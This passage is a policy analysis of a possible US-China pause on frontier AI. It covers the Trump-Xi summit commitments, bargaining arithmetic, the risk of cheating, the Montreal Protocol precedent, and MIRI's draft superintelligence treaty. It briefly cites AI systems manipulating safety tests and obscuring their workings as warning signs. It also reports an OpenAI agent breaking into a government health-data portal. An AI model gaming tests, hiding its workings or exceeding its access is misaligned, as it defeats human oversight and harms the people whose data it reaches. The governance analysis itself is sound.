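| Guardrails (November) | Trump said the leaders had agreed on some | Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control | No |
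| Military AI (November) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved | No published text | No |

The written commitments lack detail, and neither list defines an incident or specifies what either government should report. The same Chinese list does give a figure for the tariff reduction, $30 billion.

The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI". This hardly matters in ordinary talks, because Trump uses the new name for all AI, but it would matter in a treaty that capped "superintelligence", which most researchers take to mean AI far more capable than people. The leaders discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, according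 to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The military understanding may be the most important of the four, but it is also the vaguest. Bessent described it in a television interview the day after the summit (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America did not find it in any written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting presents the line about human control as something Xi said, not as a joint commitment.

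Beijing and Washington have agreed three times to hold AI talks. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) lists agreements in late 2023, May 2026 and September 2026, but mentions only one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping confirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. CCTV considers the two governments' incident channel an important breakthrough because it turns an understanding in principle into a standing arrangement. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told the programme that he understood the channel was already working. Such a channel could help the two governments sort out a false alarm during a pause, but it would not show either government what the other is training.

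Most forecasts before the September summit were about right. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, expected little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opportunity for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The full headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either. The think tank's experts had already discussed the companies' own promises in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

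### How Chinese analysts see the talks

Investors in China do not seem to expect a pause. In October, the Chinese finance site CFi.CN summarised a research note that called the AI dialogue the most substantial progress of the September summit. The note said the talks do not change "the nature of technological competition" (技术竞争本质) but do provide a "buffer window" (缓冲窗口) for chips, computing power and large models. It recommended Chinese companies that build AI infrastructure, which would make little sense if a pause were expected soon.

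In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and the Soviets took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up to nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark from an unnamed person is weak evidence of policy, but it suggests why the missile treaties may be a poor example for American advocates of a pause to use. These advocates see the treaties as a success for both sides, but a Chinese strategist may remember that the Soviet Union later collapsed.

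CCTV's programme is more favourable to cooperation. It compares AI to nuclear weapons and quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying that no country wants AI to take over. But the accidents it dwells on involve American systems, including an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health-data portal and a US military system that mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. Viewers could conclude that only American companies, not Chinese ones, need restraining.

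### A deal that keeps China in second place

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* that China will refuse any agreement that fixes it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should offer mutual terms and be prepared to threaten "throttling" if China refuses. Under the deal, the United States would give up a chance to hold China back in return for a shared slowdown. Chips and chipmaking machines are the obvious things to throttle.

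The first half of this argument depends on what the agreement freezes. If each country had to stop at its current level, China would stay some months behind for as long as the pause lasted. Japan accepted a smaller navy than its rivals' for more than a decade and then rejected the arrangement, so permanent second place does look like a poor basis for an agreement. If both countries had to stay under the same cap, Chinese labs could reach it and match American models. But the United States could still run about seven times as many copies of an equally good model, because it has about seven times as much AI compute.

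The threat is harder to assess because the United States is already carrying much of it out. It restricts sales of advanced chips and machines, and it tightened its rules on remote access three days before the Shenzhen summit. Trade and technology disputes were still unresolved when the leaders met (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A threat works only if the target expects better treatment for agreeing, so Washington would have to offer to relax some controls and hold others in reserve.

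AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests that Washington could do this by allowing exports but tying their quality to that of China's own chips, so that the American advantage stayed roughly constant. The quantity matters too. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips, each of which does about as much arithmetic as an H100. If Nvidia delivered them all, China's stock of roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents would more than double. That many chips would be an attractive incentive to join a pause, but supplying them would be dangerous if China later broke the agreement.

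Timing also limits the threat. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a contest essay, argues that the two countries have a chance to cooperate before they find ways around each other's restrictions. Goldstein and Salib's *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) had similarly argued that China's progress, shown by a model that matched the American o1, made cooperation the rational American response. China has since come closer to the frontier, and their proposal now comes with a threat.

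### Brakes without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, starts from the assumption that neither government will ever believe the other's promises. Wagman, a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, would not have them negotiate a speed limit for AI. They would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which kinds of development must slow or stop when the signs appear. The signs include:

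- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate safety tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

The two governments would need to share only a fear of losing control of AI, or of someone using it to cause mass harm. They could still disagree about privacy, censorship and what AI is for. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that detection be likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, to make complying a better choice than cheating. Gan's model uses the same test. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, also bases its case on mutual self-interest instead of trust.

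This approach has an advantage over asking for a pause today, because a government that doubts AI is dangerous can sign if it expects the pause never to take effect. That advantage would disappear quickly if the warnings came early. The "Pacing the Frontier" signatories already thought in July that leading companies might be close to automating AI research.

The countries would also have to agree on who decides whether a warning sign has appeared. Most of the signs would appear first in a company's own tests, and each government would be tempted to interpret ambiguous results in its own favour. Outsiders could more easily check the warning sign based on computing power, but the United States would probably trigger it more often because it is adding far more chips than China.

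International efforts against money laundering offer a partial precedent. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, which makes banks everywhere wary of dealing with them. This has worked fairly well on small economies, whose governments often change their laws to get off the list. Whether listing works on great powers is less clear. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but didn't blacklist it.

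### Whether China would sign and cheat

People who expect China to cheat on a pause can point to its 2015 deal with the United States on hacking. That September, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the security firm FireEye, found that break-ins by China-based groups had fallen sharply, though the decline began a year before the deal. In 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond what the deal allowed, which China denied. The deal had only two parties and no inspectors who could have settled the dispute.

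The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more extreme case, since Soviet leaders signed a ban on such weapons while secretly expanding the programme. China's government is also secretive, and an engineer at a hidden data centre would take a greater risk by talking to a foreign journalist in China than in the United States. Smuggling adds to the doubt, since even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the chips smuggled into China exceeds the size of the cluster that trained Grok 4.

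Chinese officials have their own reason to worry, because American cheating would be a greater danger than Chinese cheating if inspections were equally good in both countries. If inspectors missed 1.5 per cent of the chips in each country, the share expected in Plan A, China would have about 25,000 undetected H100-equivalents and the United States about 180,000, almost as many as were used to train Grok 4.

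The United States could also leave openly. It withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while inspectors were reporting that Iran complied, and from the INF Treaty in 2019. If a new American president left a pause agreement, China would at least have notice, but it could not take back what inspectors had learned by mapping its data centres.

### Whether the United States is the holdout

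On the public record of late 2026, the United States looks at least as likely as China to refuse a pause, although American discussion usually focuses on what to do if China refuses. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI while Xi asked for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg quoted Trump telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) had described the same contrast in September.

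Politicians in both parties share Trump's desire to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". By September 2026 Altman was among the company leaders asking to slow down, but the government had not adopted their position.

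*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That may be right about superintelligence, but it would understate China's broader AI ambitions, since Xi told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies".

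An American refusal to pause would do more damage than a Chinese one, because American companies would go on advancing the frontier much as before, whereas China would first have to reach it. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which an American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens nuclear war unless American development slows. The two governments then sign a mostly one-way agreement that lets China inspect American data centres and perhaps gives it older American models or a share of the profits. Such a threat would be a terrible way to start negotiations, but the scenario is less far-fetched than it sounds, since the United States now has about 72 per cent of world compute.

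China's statements also deserve some scepticism. A country that is behind gains from slowing the leader, and it can call for human control of AI without giving anything up. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) concludes from the September visit that neither government intends to slow down and that the rest of the world has no part in the conversation.

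Trump may also be more open to an agreement than he seems. CCTV reported that on 29 September he and the heads of six American companies signed an accord on responsible frontier development. He rejects global regulation but has spoken of guardrails agreed with China alone, so he might accept a bargain between two countries. That is a small point in favour of negotiating while only two states can build frontier AI. Public opposition to data centres adds to the pressure for a deal. García Herrero cites a poll in which about two thirds of Americans opposed building them, and reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026.

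Neither the United States nor China has offered the other a pause, so nobody can know which would refuse. The Center for American Progress warns that the groups whose work a pause would depend on may not start that work until at least one government treats pacing as a serious possibility. That delay would be harmful if, as Leicht and Singer (2026) argue in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, AI is already moving faster than most institutions can follow.

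### What each side would gain and lose, now and later

The terms each government could accept will change as China learns to make its own chips. It might produce its own AI processors around 2028, but it might not produce the most advanced chipmaking machines until the late 2030s.

| | Pause now | Pause once China supplies its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States gains | Less danger, and access for inspectors while China still needs foreign suppliers | Less danger, and an end to a race it might lose |
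| United States gives up | A lead of some months and some of its companies' growth | A smaller lead, if any |
| China gains | Less danger, a chance to draw level under a shared cap, and perhaps more chips | Less danger, with no embargo to fear |
| China gives up | The chance to overtake later | The chance to use its new factories in a race |

As a rough illustration, suppose a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves China and the United States with nothing, and a pause has a 5 per cent chance. If they survive, the two countries divide 100 points of influence over AI. If China expects 30 points after surviving a race, racing is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 points to it, so it should accept any pause that gives it at least 24 ÷ 0.95, or about 25 points. The United States expects the other 70 points and, by the same calculation, needs about 59 from a pause, so it could let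 China have up to 41. Any split that gives China between about 25 and 41 points leaves both countries better off than racing.

Now suppose that China has its own chips and both governments expect China to get 45 points from a race. By the same arithmetic, the range of shares for China that both would accept rises to between 38 and 54 points. The range is as wide as before because its width depends only on how much safer a pause is than a race. On these numbers, China's chip industry changes the terms of a pause but doesn't make one impossible. Both sides would now accept an equal split, which the United States would have rejected earlier.

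Throttling works in the opposite direction. If it cut China's expected share of a race from 30 points to 20, the range would fall to between 17 and 33. The United States would get better terms, but there would be no more room for agreement unless throttling also hurt the United States, for example by prompting China to cut off rare earths.

The calculation suggests that Salib's claim is too strong if Chinese leaders care mainly about safety and influence, because they would then accept second place on good enough terms. The claim would be correct if they cared about rank for its own sake. They might also accept 30 points today but find the same share insulting in 2030, so an agreement signed now would need a way to revise its terms without American consent.

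The arithmetic doesn't include two drawbacks of waiting. The race continues in the meantime, with whatever danger that involves, and the chip suppliers lose their leverage over China.

The bargain fails if both governments are too optimistic about a race. Suppose the United States expects 75 points from a race and China expects 45. They would need 63 and 38 points from a pause, a total of 101 when only 100 are available, so no split would satisfy both. Forecasts of when China will be able to make its own advanced chips differ by up to a decade, which makes it easy for each government to believe the one it prefers.

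## Agreements that begin without every state: the Montreal Protocol and a proposed superintelligence treaty

A pause agreed only by the United States and China would leave out more than 190 governments. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with only 29 member states, but every country had joined by 2009. This makes it the main counterexample to the view that only small groups of states can cooperate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted an AI treaty that would have to grow in a similar way from even fewer members.

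### How the ozone treaty grew

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics factories. In 1974 the scientists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Talks on a worldwide limit began in 1981 but moved slowly.

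The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to share research and set out how they could add binding rules later, but it contained no limits itself. Two months afterwards, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In October 1986 DuPont, the major American producer, announced that it could sell substitutes in volume within five years if it had the right incentives. The following September, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required members to halve their production and use of five CFCs by 1998. At later meetings they agreed to an almost complete ban, starting at the end of 1995 in rich countries and in 2010 in poorer ones.

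The Montreal Protocol could do a lot of good without most countries because chemical companies in a few rich ones made most of the world's CFCs. It needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, as long as those states accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Mexico ratified first and the United States second, both in the spring of 1988, according to the membership list in the UK Treaty Series' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The OECD counted 163 members in 1997, and the WTO dates universal membership to 2009.

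### Why countries joined

From 1 January 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, as UNEP's *Article 4* sets out. They also agreed to list products containing CFCs and to stop importing those products from non-members. A company that moved its factory to a non-member country to escape the limits would therefore lose its customers in member countries, and would lose more customers each time another country joined. Non-members that obeyed the limits and reported their figures were exempt, so a government could avoid the ban without signing.

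The treaty limits each country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. Under another rule, from 1993 countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members. Suppose a country has a limit of 80 tonnes, makes 100 and exports 20 to a non-member. Its consumption would count as 80 tonnes before 1993 and 100 afterwards, which would put it over the limit unless it cut production or persuaded its customer to join the treaty. The OECD explains that the rule was meant to encourage countries to persuade their customers to join.

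Poorer countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. Factories in rich countries could exceed their limits by 10 to 15 per cent to supply these countries, which gave them less reason to build their own CFC industries.

China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. They promised it $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. The trade bans and the fund started within about a year of each other, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

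### Minimum participation clauses

The requirement for 11 ratifications is a minimum participation clause, so the treaty binds nobody until enough states have joined. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) uses a three-stage model to show that states that would rather free-ride can still choose a binding minimum, and that a coalition of some, but not all, countries then forms.

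In Barrett's five-state game, only two states sign a treaty that has no minimum number of ratifications. If the treaty takes effect only when all five ratify it, a state gets 11 by joining and 0 by refusing, because its refusal makes the treaty collapse. All five should therefore join. But if one did refuse, the other four would each get 8 by going ahead without it and 0 by giving up. A state that expected them to go ahead would stay out and get 12. The requirement therefore prevents free-riding only if the others would really give up.

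Barrett suggests that most of these clauses only help states coordinate, since treaties usually end up with more members than the minimum. That could still be useful for a pause if each government mainly fears stopping alone, because it could ratify without running that risk.

A requirement based on shares, like Montreal's, would work badly for AI. The United States has about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, so it could meet a two-thirds requirement by itself. Even a 90 per cent requirement might not guarantee China's participation, because China has only about 10 per cent. Negotiators would do better to name the states they need, but the list has to be short. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests names 44 states that must all ratify it, and it has still not taken effect.

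### Why Montreal was an easy case

Barrett argues that the benefits of banning CFCs so far exceeded the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted. The treaty only had to bring in poorer countries and keep production from moving to countries outside it. In Barrett's theory, large treaties can hold when cooperation adds little to what states would do anyway, as with CFCs.

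Phasing out CFCs didn't look easy at the time. American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, and installed equipment worth $128 billion relied on them. Industry insisted that no affordable substitutes existed. According to the OECD, later case studies found that many American industries had replaced CFCs faster, more cheaply or with greater environmental benefits than predicted. Barrett was writing a decade after the treaty, when this was already clear. Governments might also be overestimating how much they would lose from an AI pause, though there is no comparable evidence yet.

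A pause still looks much harder to achieve than the CFC ban. A large country that banned CFCs protected its own people to some extent whatever others did, but one that paused AI alone would gain little. CFC makers could also sell substitutes to the same customers. The nearest equivalents in AI are today's models and specialised systems, such as those for medicine. MIRI's draft treaty would allow both, but they wouldn't replace the profits or the military advantage that companies and governments expect from better models.

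### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that a pause by the United States and China alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. The two governments would therefore lead a coalition and try to bring in all other countries.

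| Amount of training, in operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Allowed without oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft is stricter than a freeze at today's level. Companies could keep running the larger models they already have. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and because training methods may improve.

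Members would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. An unregistered group of 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would be a much bigger problem. That is roughly the smallest site that intelligence agencies can probably find, and at the same speed per chip it would pass the limit in just over a day and reach about 86 times the limit in 100 days.

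The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would set policy by consensus and fund the regular budget. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits as AI changed. In an emergency, its director could change a limit for 30 days without the Council's approval. MIRI's *Summary* covers all 15 articles of the draft and mentions no minimum number of ratifications, but the treaty could hardly start without the United States and China, since they would run it.

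Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all this at once. The early stages they propose include a joint declaration, secure channels between officials, yearly disclosures about the most powerful systems, and advance notice of large training runs. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but not on the disclosures or the advance notice.

### What holdouts could do

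The MIRI Technical Governance Team has published a list of the ways in which holdouts could harm the coalition, along with its answers.

| What a holdout could do | MIRI's answer |
|---|---|
| Build superintelligence itself | Refuse it chips and chipmaking machines, then impose sanctions or sabotage the project |
| Start a race, if members doubt they can stop it | Share intelligence to find the project early |
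| Improve algorithms or chips until small data centres become dangerous | Tighten the treaty's limits quickly and disrupt the research |
| Host secret research for a member | Forbid members' citizens and companies to help, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers |
| Attract AI researchers from member countries | Threaten to arrest those who do banned work abroad, and fund safer jobs for others |
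| Develop a more capable model than members have | Deny it the chips needed to run the model cheaply |
| Undercut members' companies, which then lobby against the treaty | Ban imports of its AI services |
| Make members pay to monitor it | Have large economies pay for most of the early monitoring |

Countries that join would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would also get technical help. These incentives and the import bans resemble the measures that worked for the Montreal Protocol. They should work best on governments that want AI mainly for their economies.

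The proposed treaty is weaker at dealing with research in states that don't join. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so a holdout would need to attract very few people. It could also publish a better training method, and an import ban could not keep that method out of member states.

Tightening the limits helps only for a while. If training methods kept improving at their historical pace, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips within two years to give the same protection. The MIRI team acknowledges that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects that a holdout with few chips would need many years to reach that point.

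### Penalties against a large state

Banning a holdout's AI services would cost the coalition little, so the threat would be credible. Montreal's trade bans covered only CFCs and related products, so they were credible for the same reason. But such a narrow ban mainly deters states that have little to gain by staying out. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military superiority would hardly give that up to protect its software exports.

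General sanctions would hurt a holdout more, but they would also hurt the coalition. Cutting off trade with a small country might be affordable, but cutting off trade with India or the European Union would be extremely expensive. The MIRI team points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both. That gives the coalition real influence if both governments are willing to use it. Even then, sanctions can fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

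Punishing the United States or China would be harder still. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material consequences for breaking an AI agreement and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Under MIRI's draft, the Council needs consensus to order a short-notice inspection or declare a violation, so either country could block a case against itself. Permanent members of the Security Council can do the same under the Biological Weapons Convention.

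The draft partly compensates by letting each country gather its own intelligence and act on it without the Council's approval. In practice, the penalty for an American violation would be whatever China was willing to do about it, and vice versa.

### When penalties become attacks

If sanctions fail, the draft allows members to sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They must treat force as a last resort, publish their reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the danger has passed. They may not use an attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Each member decides for itself whether the evidence justifies an attack, and the Council reviews the decision later.

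Such an attack could start a war. Members promise not to treat a properly limited attack as aggression, but a holdout has made no such promise. The military strikes that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents were against Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in Russia or India would be far more dangerous, so those governments might not believe that members would do it. A member could also attack because of bad intelligence, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

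MIRI argues that governments that understood the danger of superintelligence might attack projects to build it even without a treaty. On this view, a treaty makes war less likely because it offers inspections and ways to settle disputes before anyone attacks. This argument is plausible for governments that share MIRI's fears, but it is less likely to reassure a holdout that thinks the United States and China are exaggerating the danger to keep AI for themselves.

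### Rules made by two powers

Under MIRI's draft, the Executive Council could amend the treaty for everyone, while most members could only make recommendations. The Montreal Protocol's members, by contrast, could tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote, as long as the states in favour accounted for at least half of the members' consumption of those chemicals.

Sales of chipmaking machines would also need the Council's unanimous approval, so the Netherlands would need both the United States and China to agree before ASML could sell a machine to Germany. Dutch ministers already object when the United States alone tries to control ASML's exports.

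Scher and colleagues reply that a small Council can act quickly and could later admit other states with power over AI development. Their draft is also fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one important way, because the two leading powers would accept the same limits on new training as everyone else.

Taiwan is a special problem because it makes almost all leading AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Montreal Protocol's exception for non-members that complied is another useful precedent.

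### Middle powers that build their own models

Some governments might prefer to build their own frontier models. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues urge middle-sized economies to do this together. They argue that these countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese models, which the supplier could restrict or cut off, or use less AI and fall behind.

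Pooling makes sense because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people will use it. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Few countries could afford that alone. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and two of them together would have about as many chips as the cluster that trained Grok 4.

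The partnership could also draw on a large pool of talent. Of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. Fewer than 87 may be available, because the count includes people who have moved to American companies and might not want to return.

If the partnership succeeded, three parties would be able to train frontier AI instead of two. Extending Gan's model to three equal states suggested that a third could prevent a pause from starting. But the partnership would probably not equal the United States or China for some time. Abecassis and colleagues think that matching either country's spending is neither feasible nor necessary in the short term. They also acknowledge that the project would rely on American chips, so the United States could slow it down.

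The partnership aims in part to prevent the United States or China from setting the rules alone. A pause that gave middle powers a real say might therefore weaken their reasons for building frontier models. It would also stop the leaders from pulling further ahead.

MIRI's limit, however, would prevent middle powers from ever training models as large as those that American and Chinese companies already run. Japan rejected this kind of permanent inequality in the naval treaty. Middle powers could use open-weight models instead, but the draft would restrict further training of those too. A higher limit would let middle powers catch up and might persuade more of them to join, but it would, by design, increase the number of states near the frontier.

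### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is seeking a broader agreement with lighter duties. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The list omits a cap on training, so governments could sign without giving up frontier AI.

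The ozone treaties suggest that a weak agreement can lead to a strong one, because the Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention within 30 months. But members of the Biological Weapons Convention have failed for decades to add inspections. One reason for the difference may be that the Vienna Convention provided for separate protocols, so a state that disliked the Montreal Protocol could stay out but could not stop others from going ahead. If the Manchester Compact had a similar provision, the United States and China could add a training cap later without the consent of every other member.

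### How members could leave, and when the treaty would end

MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice from any member that wants to leave. During that year the member would have to disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking machines, or hand them over. If the former member then tried to build superintelligence, the coalition could still attack its AI projects.

A small country might comply, but the United States seems very unlikely to scrap some 12 million H100-equivalents because a new president disliked the treaty. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's data centres. These switches would make leaving the treaty much harder, but a hostile government could also use them to cut off services that hospitals and banks rely on.

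Finke recommends four months' notice for a different reason. An outsider with enough chips could build a frontier data centre in about that time, and members need to be free to resume training before the outsider catches up. Under MIRI's 12-month rule, the outsider could have an eight-month head start unless the coalition stopped its project by other means.

A four-month notice period is fairly short but not unusual. Finke places it at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. The recommendation assumes that members have no reliable way to predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If members controlled the chip supply, they would probably have more warning and could accept a longer notice period. If data centres became quicker to build, the period would have to be shorter. The drawback of a short period is that a member could prepare quietly before announcing its departure,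 leaving the others only four months to respond.

The two proposals also differ on how long a pause should last. MIRI's has no end date, and Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after certain conditions are met, such as years of success in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development.

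A fixed period is easy to verify and has many precedents, but companies that expected it to end could use its final months to prepare for a race. It would also give members a set date for bringing in any state that had become able to build frontier AI since they signed, which the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow never provided for.
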